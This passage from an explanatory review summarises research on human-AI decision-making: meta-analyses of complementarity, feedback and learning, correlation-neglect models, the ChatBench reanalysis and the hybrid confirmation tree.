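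The confidence measures in the oversight study were only moderately informative. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.68 for Gemini's stated confidence and 0.64 for agreement within the human committees. With Gemini, one fitted rule always selected the AI's answer, so it missed all 418 held-out items on which the unaided committee could have corrected the AI.

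A model's confidence is misleading when the model makes the same mistake every time. One measure of confidence was how many of five answers from the model agreed. On the unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times for 39 items that the unaided committees had judged correctly, and the rule kept Sonnet's answer on all 39.

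## What 106 experiments show when pooled

Each experiment described so far used its own task, participants and AI, so we can't tell from any one of them what usually happens. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments to estimate the typical effect of working with an AI and find out what makes that effect larger or smaller.

### Which experiments counted

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for studies published from January 2020 to June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report an original experiment in English. It also had to give the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to calculate how much participants varied. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Many experiments tested several displays or used several measures, so the researchers had 370 comparisons, which they call effect sizes.

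In 336 of the comparisons, people chose among options or gave a number. In the other 34, they created something, such as a text. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its output and a person then made the final decision. The pooled set excludes the many experiments that never measured the AI's performance alone.

Some of the experiments measured accuracy, and others measured error or quality. Hedges' g puts these results on one scale by expressing the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If assisted people are right 75% of the time on average and unaided people 70%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

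g depends on the number of cases each person judges as well as the gain in accuracy, because scores based on fewer cases are noisier. A larger g therefore does not always mean a larger gain. Among equally skilled people who are right 70% of the time, chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points over 20 cases and 4.6 over 100. A 5-point gain would then be a g of 0.5 in the 20-case experiment and 1.1 in the 100-case one.

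### The results and the changing baseline

On average across the 106 experiments, people assisted by AI did better than unaided people by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did worse than whichever performed better alone, the human or the AI, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

| | Comparisons | Against the human alone | Against the AI alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
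| All | 370 | +0.64 | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | +0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.40 | +2.20 | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.52 | +1.07 | +0.19 |

In the last column, AI help seems to work when people are better than the AI and fail when they are worse, partly because the baseline changes from the human in the first case to the AI in the second.

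Suppose a display adds 4 points to people's accuracy on every task. If unaided people are right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, assisted people reach 84%, 4 points above the better baseline. If unaided people are instead right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, assisted people reach 74%, 6 points below the better baseline, even though the display helped them just as much. By this measure, a display that everyone ignored would score 0 in the first case and −10 in the second.

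In the real data, people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI was better than they were (0.74) than when they were better than the AI (0.40). When the AI was better, they closed a little over half the gap between their unaided performance and the AI's. This counts as a loss only because the result is compared with the AI's performance.

In the comparisons where the human was better, the 0.40 and the 0.46 estimate the same thing, since the human is the better baseline. They differ because they come from separate regressions. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed those 121 comparisons on their own, both figures were 0.39.

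The choice of baseline does not explain that gain. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it could not occur if assisted people's performance were the average of their unassisted performance and the AI's. As with the birds, the gain may come from people knowing when to trust the AI, from their reluctance to switch answers, or from both.

The estimated gain over the human alone may also be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern overall when they compared the human and AI together with whichever did better alone. But when the human does better alone than the AI, the two comparisons are the same, so any such bias would affect both.

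The overall figure of −0.23 also depends on which tasks researchers chose. The average effect was −0.54 in the 67% of comparisons where the AI was better and +0.46 in the rest. Weighting these two averages by their shares gives −0.21, close to the published figure. If the comparisons had been split evenly between the two kinds of task, the overall figure would be about −0.04.

The advantage of creation tasks may have a similar cause. Their average of +0.19 was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly higher than the −0.27 for decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work people can supply the ideas and leave the routine parts to the AI. But working with the AI improved people's performance no more in creation tasks than in decision tasks. Subtracting the "human alone" column from the "AI alone" column gives a rough measure of people's lead over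 the AI. People trailed the AI by about 0.4 in decision tasks and led it by about 0.55 in creation tasks.

Results also improved over time, from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to +0.11 for those published in 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues see this as a possible sign of progress, but at least part of the improvement probably came from testing AI that was weaker relative to the participants. By the same subtraction, people scored about 0.85 below the AI in the 2020 studies and about 0.24 above it in the 2022 studies.

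In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one of the paper's reviewers objected to an earlier version. The reviewer argued that working together is unlikely to raise average performance if either the person or the AI is much better on average, and that the real reason to keep people involved is to catch rare errors. The first claim is too strong. A person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time could together reach 92% if their errors were independent and someone always picked the right answer when either had it. The concern about rare errors is a real limitation of any analysis of average performance.

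### How much the experiments varied

The results varied widely, and 97.7% of the variation (the I² statistic) can't be put down to chance differences between samples of participants. About three-quarters of all the variation was between experiments, and most of the rest was between comparisons within the same experiment.

The model's estimates imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1 around the average of −0.23. If they follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie between roughly −2.4 and +1.9, and about 42% are above zero. Similarly, assisted people beat the better baseline in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks. The average is therefore of little use for choosing a display for a particular task.

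The experiments had also all appeared by June 2023, before current models, and in 65 of the comparisons the researchers simulated the AI. The results are still informative about how people use predictions, but models have since become much better at many tasks. More tasks now belong in the row where the AI alone is more accurate than people alone. In that row, assisted people improved the most on their own performance but still did worse than the AI alone.

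### Explanations, confidence displays and participants

| | Against the human alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +0.65 | −0.21 |
| Explanation | +0.62 | −0.25 |
| No confidence display | +0.66 | −0.29 |
| Confidence display | +0.59 | −0.12 |
| Crowd workers | +0.62 | −0.29 |
| Other participants | +0.66 | −0.14 |

None of these differences was significant. Experts and non-experts both fell 0.23 short of the better baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and confidence displays and more on relative skill, the type of task and how people and AI divide the work.

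This evidence is weaker than a randomized comparison, because the experiments with a confidence display differed from the others in many other ways. The estimates are also imprecise, with an interval of −0.31 to +0.07 with a display and −0.50 to −0.08 without one, so a display could still have a worthwhile benefit. It could also help on some tasks and do harm on others, which would leave the average unchanged.

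### Did people have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the pooled result is too pessimistic because most participants had no opportunity to learn when to rely on the AI. They re-examined all 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 10 studies gave participants the correct answers during the main task, and those studies supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

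| | Comparisons | Against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

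There is fairly strong evidence that people did better with both the predicted label and an explanation than with an explanation alone. The estimated difference is 0.60, though its interval runs from 0 to 0.94. The evidence that people shown both achieved complementarity is weaker, since the interval for that group includes zero.

None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so something else about the studies with feedback may explain their better results. The 24 comparisons with both feedback and explanations come from just four studies. In one of these, by Bansal and colleagues, evenly matched cases made complementarity easier to achieve with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis, adjusting for each of the original meta-analysis's other factors in turn, and the effects kept the same direction in all 12 models. But with so few studies, statistical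 adjustment can't do much to separate the effect of feedback from the effects of other factors. There is also some doubt about which comparisons included explanations, because Berger and colleagues count 172 and there are 142 in the original paper, although both used the same data.

Three experiments described earlier don't support the idea that feedback makes explanations useful. Bansal, Alufaisan, Marusich and their colleagues all gave participants feedback and compared displays with and without explanations. The explanations did not make people significantly more accurate. These experiments don't show whether feedback helps people who already see explanations, which researchers could test only by varying both feedback and explanations.

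Averaging over a whole session may also hide learning. Berger and colleagues looked at three data sets that recorded each answer in order, and found that people learned to side with the AI when it was better than them, provided the display gave them useful clues. If that is typical, the benefit of feedback could be larger than the table suggests. "Learning effects in human–machine interaction remain virtually unexplored," Julian Berger said in idw's press release *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), which announced the paper's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

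The same gap exists in a broader set of studies. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They divide the effect of long-term use into two parts:

Effect of long-term use = immediate effect + habituation effect

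The immediate effect is how much the tool changes a first-time user's accuracy, compared with having no tool. The habituation effect is the difference in accuracy between long-term and first-time users at the same point in time. If a tool adds 5 points at first but people then stop checking its output and lose 7, the long-term effect is a loss of 2 points. A single session of 30 cases mostly measures the immediate effect.

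Habituation can also help, if people learn which predictions to trust. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping the AI's assistance at random times for different people, while others have it throughout or never. This would also measure what they call the skilling effect, the difference in performance between people who have lost a tool they were used to and people who never had it.

Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. A radiologist may never learn whether a faint shadow was cancer. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

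### When does a wrong answer count as a mistake?

People assisted by an AI can do worse than the AI without having reasoned badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information to work out the best choice. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition.

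One of their examples is an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book a flight after seeing an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how common delays are. If the AI is equally accurate for delayed and punctual flights, a prediction of "delayed" is right 80% of the time when half of all flights are delayed, but only 31% of the time when 10% are. In the second case, people who want to be right as often as possible should ignore that prediction. Someone who follows it looks overreliant, but couldn't have known this without being told how common delays are.

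The best decision also depends on how participants are paid. In one version of the example, participants gain 50 cents for booking a punctual flight and lose $1 for booking a delayed one. If they don't book, they lose 50 cents when the flight is punctual and gain 80 cents when it is delayed. Under these rules, participants earn more on average by not booking once the chance of a delay is above about 36%. A participant who sees "on time" with 60% confidence faces a 40% chance of delay, and so should not book even though the label is probably right. A researcher who measured only accuracy could count that choice as underreliance. In 25 of the 39 studies, the researchers judged answers by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay.

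Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized experiment can still show whether the AI changed people's accuracy. Their objection therefore weakens the claim that people fell short of the AI because of bias, but it doesn't affect the pooled results of +0.64 and −0.23.

Missing information can't explain every shortfall, though. In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, people who judged every statement received well-calibrated probabilities, feedback and payment for correct answers, but were still about one percentage point less accurate than the AI.

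Feedback can supply some of the missing information by showing people how often the AI is right. But Hullman and colleagues note that people learn very little from one case. If an AI is right 80% of the time, even a person who remembered every result from 30 cases would typically misestimate its accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Learning which kinds of cases it gets wrong would take longer.

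### Newer pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. Their results of October 26, 2026 cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). There is no clear sign that this shortfall has changed since 2024. It looks larger, but it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

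Only 171 of the comparisons measured the AI alone, so the second figure comes from about 9% of the data. The experiments also tested much more than displayed predictions, and some measured speed or creative quality.

AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and so did an agent built on a different company's model. Its judgments matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full papers, and it found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The samples were small for a review that started from more than 15,000 records.

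Unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with larger gains over the human alone. As with the fake reviews, that may only mean that explanations led people to follow an AI that was better than they were. Crowd workers gained less than other participants. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results against both baselines. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test, because the analysis compared different experiments and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

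Reviews of AI in healthcare find much the same. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but complementarity was less common than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, reports that most found benefits. However, researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

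In *From Tool to Teammate*, a recent randomized trial, 70 clinicians diagnosed cases either with traditional resources or with a custom GPT system that combined their assessment with its own and pointed out where the two differed. They were right 75% of the time with traditional resources, 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first. The AI alone scored 90%. The assisted clinicians' scores were not significantly different from the AI's, but based on these averages, assistance closed about half to two-thirds of the gap between clinicians using traditional resources and the AI. People in the 2024 meta-analysis who worked with an AI better than themselves closed a similar share of the gap.

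## Why an accurate prediction can make a person less accurate

In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists became less accurate when they saw an AI probability in the middle of the range, although the AI was better than most of them. Seeing a prediction cannot lower the average accuracy of someone who weighs evidence correctly, because they can always ignore it, though it may mislead them in some individual cases.

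But people may not weigh the evidence correctly. The radiologists seemed to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were reading, an error called correlation neglect.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely at the start. Evidence X favours A by 3 to 1, meaning X is three times as likely to turn up if A is right as if B is right. The person also has private evidence Y, which favours B by 4 to 1. Together they favour B by 4 to 3, so B is right with probability 4/7, or 57%, and the person should choose B.

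Suppose an AI that has seen only X reports A. The person already has X, so the report adds no information. But if they treat it as new evidence, they multiply the odds by 3 again and get 9 to 4 in favour of A. They then think A is 69% likely and switch to it, although the real probability of A is still 43%.

The same arithmetic would be correct if the AI's prediction were based on different evidence of the same strength. The person judges the AI's reliability correctly but is mistaken about where its prediction came from.

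If X and Y have these strengths on every question, X points to the right answer 75% of the time and Y 80%. They conflict on 35% of questions. Without the AI, the person follows Y on those questions and is right 80% of the time overall. With the AI, the person follows X instead, and their overall accuracy falls to 75%.

A better AI can do more harm than a worse one. Suppose X consists of two clues, one favouring A over B by 6:5 and the other by 5:2. An AI that uses only the first clue moves the person's odds from 3:4 to 3.6:4, so they keep B. An AI that uses both moves the odds to 9:4, so they switch to A.

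*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much independence matters. A disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If both flags came from the same shadow on the same image, the chance would still be 6.5%, but a doctor who treated the flags as independent would believe it was 83%.

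### How much overlap does it take?

In Amin and colleagues' February 2026 model, a person and an AI each see some of a large pool of equally informative clues and use them to estimate an unknown number. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable both sources are but wrongly assumes that λ is zero.

Amin and colleagues first prove a general result for squared error and some related measures:

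Gain over the human alone = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it

The value is what an ideal user would gain, so it is never negative. The penalty is how far a real user falls short of the ideal one.

Let *k*, *u* and *v* be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, of the person's clues and of the AI's clues. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher number means better information. With *T* = *k* + *u* + *v*, the average squared errors are:

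- Person alone: 1/(*k* + *u*)
- AI alone: 1/(*k* + *v*)
- Person who sees the AI's estimate and neglects the overlap: 1/*T* + 2λ*v*/*T*²

The next table applies these formulas with *k* = *u* = 1. Lower errors are better.

| AI's precision (*v*) | Overlap (λ) | Person alone | AI alone | Assisted person | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | Person alone |
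| 1 | 60% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | Assisted person |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | AI alone |
| 1 | 85% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.522 | Either one alone |

When overlap is below 50%, the AI always helps, because most of what it adds is new. Above 50%, the AI helps only when *v* exceeds (2λ − 1)(*k* + *u*), so a weak AI does harm. A strong enough AI does better alone than the assisted person. In this example, if overlap is above 75%, the assisted person cannot beat both baselines, whatever the AI's precision.

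In the last row, an ideal user would have cut the error by 0.020, but the penalty for double counting is 0.042, so the error rises by 0.022.

Improving the AI may not reduce the overlap between the clues it uses and the clues people use. If a better AI draws more clues at random from the same pool, the proportion that people already use stays the same. The overlap changes only if the AI gets different information, such as data from a new sensor, or if people change what they look at.

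### Two possible answers, and how far people trust the AI

The same six researchers published a second model in November 2026. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, study a choice between two equally likely answers, which is closer to the experiments with predicted labels. They also add a trust weight, β. The person works with log-odds, the logarithms of the odds, so that adding them is the same as multiplying odds:

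Combined log-odds = own log-odds + β × AI's log-odds

At β = 1 the person gives the AI's evidence full weight, and at β = 0.5 half. This rule describes complete neglect of the overlap, and the paper also allows for partial awareness. If *u* and *v* again measure the strength of the person's and the AI's evidence, and the log-odds are normally distributed, the accuracies are:

- Person alone: Φ(√(*u*/2))
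- AI alone: Φ(√(*v*/2))
- Assisted person: Φ((*u* + β*v*) / √(2*u* + 2β(β + 2λ)*v*))

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

A weak AI can make a person less accurate whenever λ is above 1 − β/2. The next table applies the model's thresholds to a person who is right 76% of the time without the AI.

| Trust (β) | Overlap above which a weak AI does harm | AI accuracy needed to help, at 90% overlap | AI accuracy at which the AI alone is better, at 50% overlap |
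|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 74.5% | 82.3% |

With full trust and 90% overlap, improving the AI initially makes the person less accurate. As the AI improves from guessing to about 65% accuracy, the assisted person's accuracy falls from 76.0% to 75.1%. Beyond that point, the AI's new information starts to outweigh the extra double counting, and the person's accuracy returns to 76.0% when the AI reaches 73.6%.

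For a person who gives the AI exactly full weight, these losses are at most about 1.4 percentage points under the formula, whatever the overlap and however accurate the person is. (The loss in the worked example was 5 points because all the evidence came in two large pieces.) Double counting alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large fall in average accuracy. In this model, a large fall also requires overtrust.

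According to the press release, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a team with high overlap and strong correlation neglect will perform worse than either member alone. That can happen in the February model, as in the last row of the first table, but not in the November paper's main theorem. Being too sure makes a person's estimate of a number less accurate, because they move too far from what was known beforehand, but when they choose between two equally likely answers, the only possible error is choosing the wrong one.

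### When too little trust helps

In the worked example, the person switches to A because they multiply the odds by 3 a second time. If they gave the AI's report less than about 26% of its apparent weight, they would still be double counting, but they would keep B.

In other cases, too little trust lowers accuracy, because the person also discounts what the AI adds. By the thresholds in the second table, lower trust lets a less accurate AI be useful, but it also lowers the accuracy the AI needs to outperform the assisted person on its own.

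For a person who neglects the overlap completely, the accuracy formula is highest when:

β = *u*(1 − λ) / (*u* − λ*v*)

The best β is below 1 only when the AI is less accurate than the person. At 90% overlap, with a person who is right 76% of the time and an AI that is right 65% of the time, it is about 0.13. When the two are equally accurate, the best β is exactly 1. In that case an ideal user would also give them equal weight, so double counting makes the person overconfident without changing their answer. Undertrust therefore protects against a weak AI that repeats what people already know, but when the AI is more accurate than the person, undertrust only lowers accuracy.

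### What the ChatBench data show

Kong and colleagues applied their model to an existing data set, ChatBench (2025), in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning with help from GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. They used 2,199 cases, from 315 workers, in which the worker first answered alone and the AI then gave a definite answer.

Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI help. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, significantly less often than GPT-4o alone (88.4%). Workers with Llama were right 79.5% of the time, about the same as Llama alone (78.7%). Workers responded to the two models in much the same way, and they gained about 8 points more from GPT-4o almost entirely because GPT-4o was right more often.

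Workers gave the AI's information a little over a quarter of the ideal weight (the estimated trust weight was 0.285). But the researchers measured the strength of that information by asking each model the same question about 50 times and counting how often it was right, while the workers saw only one conversation. In 62% of cases, the model was right every time or wrong every time, which the researchers entered as 99.5% or 0.5%. A weight of 0.285 turns 99.5% into about 82%, which doesn't seem unreasonable for someone who couldn't know that the model would give the right answer 50 times in a row.

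Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's, using only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question, to see what better-calibrated trust would achieve. When the worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the rule chose GPT-4o's answer about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for the real workers. The rule raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. The workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes spot a mistake, but that reasoning was not an input to the rule.

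The data are much less informative about double counting. Kong and colleagues' preferred estimates of the overlap are 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, but another method gave 48% and 37%. At a trust weight of 0.285, the model predicts harm only when the overlap is above 86%, so this harm could not have appeared in the ChatBench data. Depending on the method, workers are estimated to have allowed for anywhere from about a third of the overlap to all of it. The researchers reject the hypothesis that workers ignored the overlap completely, but they can't say how much of it workers ignored.

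### Losing accuracy without a mistake in reasoning

A prediction can lead to worse decisions even when the person reasons correctly. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies people who can spend time or effort gathering more evidence after seeing the AI's advice. The advice may make them confident enough to skip a test that would have improved the decision. Skipping it can be sensible for them because it saves effort, but the final decision is worse.

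Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen only when there are at least three possible states of the world, so it can't happen when the only states are "fracture" and "no fracture". In their three-state example, a treatment helps severely ill patients a lot, helps low-risk patients a little and harms a third group. The result also depends on some distinctions mattering more than others. If every correct classification is worth the same, and the effort of gathering evidence follows a standard measure based on how much uncertainty the evidence removes, the AI's advice can't make the decision worse on average. This mechanism therefore explains serious medical errors better than it explains a fall in the share of correct classifications.

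People may also not know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a rational person who doesn't know this can use an AI and be certain of doing better on average. If the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from the person, a cautious rule guarantees an improvement as long as the AI is known to be at least somewhat informative. If they tend to err in the same direction, an improvement can be guaranteed only if the AI is known to be good enough, or the person is inaccurate enough, to offset the correlation between their errors. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social science questions. Prompts that asked the model, for example, to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

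### Conditions that do not depend on how people think

The October 2026 paper by Campagner and colleagues makes no assumptions about how people combine evidence. It classifies cases only by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. Two conditions matter:

- **Human Correction.** When the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than it is right.
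- **Algorithmic Correction.** When the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the person was wrong more often than they were right.

If people keep every answer the AI agrees with, these conditions are the same as the two requirements for complementarity given earlier, that a person using the AI be more accurate than the AI alone and more accurate than the person alone. In the worked example, Algorithmic Correction fails because the person is right to switch to the AI's answer only three times in seven.

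Campagner and colleagues also prove a version for people who sometimes change answers the AI agreed with. In one of their clinical studies, for example, orthopaedic specialists looked for spinal fractures in 288 readings. They changed 26 answers that the AI had agreed with, 10 from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong, for a net loss of 6 correct answers. When they switched to the AI's answer, they gained 38 correct answers and lost 5, a net gain of 33. Their total gain over working alone was therefore 33 − 6 = 27 answers, or 9.4 percentage points. When they overruled the AI, they were right 45 times and wrong 9 times, a net gain of 36 over the AI's answers. After subtracting the same 6, they beat the AI by 30 answers, or 10.4 points.

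These conditions are a form of accounting, so they hold whatever people's reasons for their choices. But this also means they can't predict what will happen with a new AI. Kong and colleagues' model can, but only if people combine evidence the way it assumes. Under both approaches, accuracy alone doesn't determine whether showing a prediction helps. A "no free lunch" theorem gives a similar result for rules that use only the overall accuracy of the person and of the AI.

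### Evidence from people

There is some direct evidence that people neglect correlation. Amin and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people combined information from several sources as if they were independent. A model in which the radiologists make this mistake also fitted their probabilities best.

The rule for adding log-odds has predicted people's revisions less well elsewhere. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, saw an AI's label and could revise their estimate. If the label "under 21" divides the odds of "over 21" by 3, the rule predicts that someone who had said 50% will drop by 25 points, and someone who had said 95% by only about 9. In the experiment, people who had been almost sure of the answer opposite to the label moved further than people who had been unsure. Two simpler rules,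 in which people move part of the way towards a belief that fits the label, predicted the average changes better.

When the AI agreed with people, its label also changed their estimates less than would be expected if they were double counting the evidence. People who already thought there was more than about a 62% chance that the person in the photograph was over 21 barely changed their estimate, on average, when the label was "over 21". Perhaps they realised that an AI looking at the same photograph adds little when it agrees. But only 47% of participants clearly showed this pattern individually, and the experiment did not measure how much their information overlapped with the AI's.

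The models' most distinctive predictions remain untested. Neither MIT paper has experimental evidence that more overlap in evidence makes the same AI less useful, that a better AI can do more harm, or that lower trust protects people from a weak one. In all seven of Campagner and colleagues' clinical studies, clinicians were more accurate with the AI than alone, so those studies don't show the predicted harm either. Researchers could test these predictions by keeping the AI's accuracy fixed and varying how much of its evidence participants have already seen.

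## Collecting the human and AI judgements separately

In this approach, a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers into a decision. Because people never see the AI's label, they can't count its evidence twice, follow it blindly or dismiss it. Asking people to answer before they see the label still leaves them to decide what to do with it.

### How the hybrid confirmation tree works

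One such rule is the hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, analysed mathematically and on existing data:

1. A person and the AI judge the case without seeing each other's answers.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing either answer, and this decides it.

On a yes-or-no question, the outcome is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person works only when the first person and the AI disagree. At least one person has always chosen the final answer, which may matter where the law requires human oversight.

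If people are right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q* and all errors are independent, then:

Accuracy of the tree = *pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*qp*

The terms cover the three ways to succeed: the first person and the AI are both right, both people are right but the AI is wrong, or the second person and the AI are right but the first person is wrong. The next table applies the formula to the two pairs from the first worked examples.

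| Human alone | AI alone | Label shown | Tree | Three people voting | People per case (tree) | People per case (vote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 72.4% | 74.4% | 64.8% | 1.44 | 2.48 |
| 80% | 70% | 82.2% | 86.4% | 89.6% | 1.38 | 2.32 |

If errors are independent, the tree is more accurate than one person whenever the AI is better than chance, and more accurate than three people voting whenever the AI is better than a person. It is more accurate than the AI only when the square of the odds that a person is right exceeds the odds that the AI is right, because it takes two people to overrule the AI. For example, if people are right 60% of the time, the tree can improve on an AI with up to 69% accuracy. If they are right 80% of the time, that limit rises to 94%.

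In practice, errors overlap, which makes this even harder. In six data sets, including deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and skin lesions, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than three people voting and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six.

### Compared with showing the label

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with showing people the label, using the ten data sets behind the average acceptance rates given earlier. These data sets contain 41,809 choices by 1,229 people and include the hotel, beer and book reviews, the ChatGPT headlines and the Pennsylvania rearrest predictions.

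| Task | Tree's gain over showing the label (points) | 95% interval | Cases that needed a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 6.6 | 3.0 to 10.3 | 49% |
| Rearrest | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 | 38% |
| Skin lesions (whether to biopsy) | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 | 42% |
| Skin lesions (melanoma or not) | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
| News headlines | 3.0 | −4.2 to 9.9 | 48% |
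| Colon lesions, experts | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
| Book reviews | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 22% |
| Colon lesions, non-experts | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |
| Beer reviews | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 | 30% |

The tree was ahead in all ten, although four of the intervals include zero. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (3.73 to 5.27). This matches an average weighted by number of cases, in which the rearrest data count for more than half. If every data set counts equally, the average gain is 3.4 points.

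The tree's advantage comes from how it settles disagreements.

| | Share of all cases | Right answer after seeing the label | Right answer from the tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disagreed and was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI disagreed and was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's label mostly kept their own answer. When the AI was right, the tie-breaker sided with it about twice as often as they did, which added 0.21 × 37 = 7.8 points to the tree's accuracy. The tie-breaker also sided with the AI more often than they did when it was wrong, which subtracted 0.13 × 33 = 4.3 points, for a net gain of about 3.5 points.

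### Poor judgement of advice, or too little of it?

People can use advice badly because they can't tell good advice from bad or because they take too little of it. Berger and colleagues separate the two with measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is a correct label that contradicts the person. The measures use the earlier acceptance rates, *a* for correct labels and *w* for wrong ones:

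- Discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*w*)
- Response bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*a*) + *z*(*w*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Someone who accepts correct and wrong labels equally often has a *d′* of zero. *c* is positive for people who tend to reject advice and negative for those who tend to accept it. The table applies the formulas to acceptance rates given here and in earlier sections.

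| | *a* | *w* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten data sets | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Hotel reviews, label only | 29% | 22% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Hotel reviews, label and stated accuracy | 61% | 41% | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| Knee lesions (MRI) | 16% | 9% | 0.35 | 1.17 |
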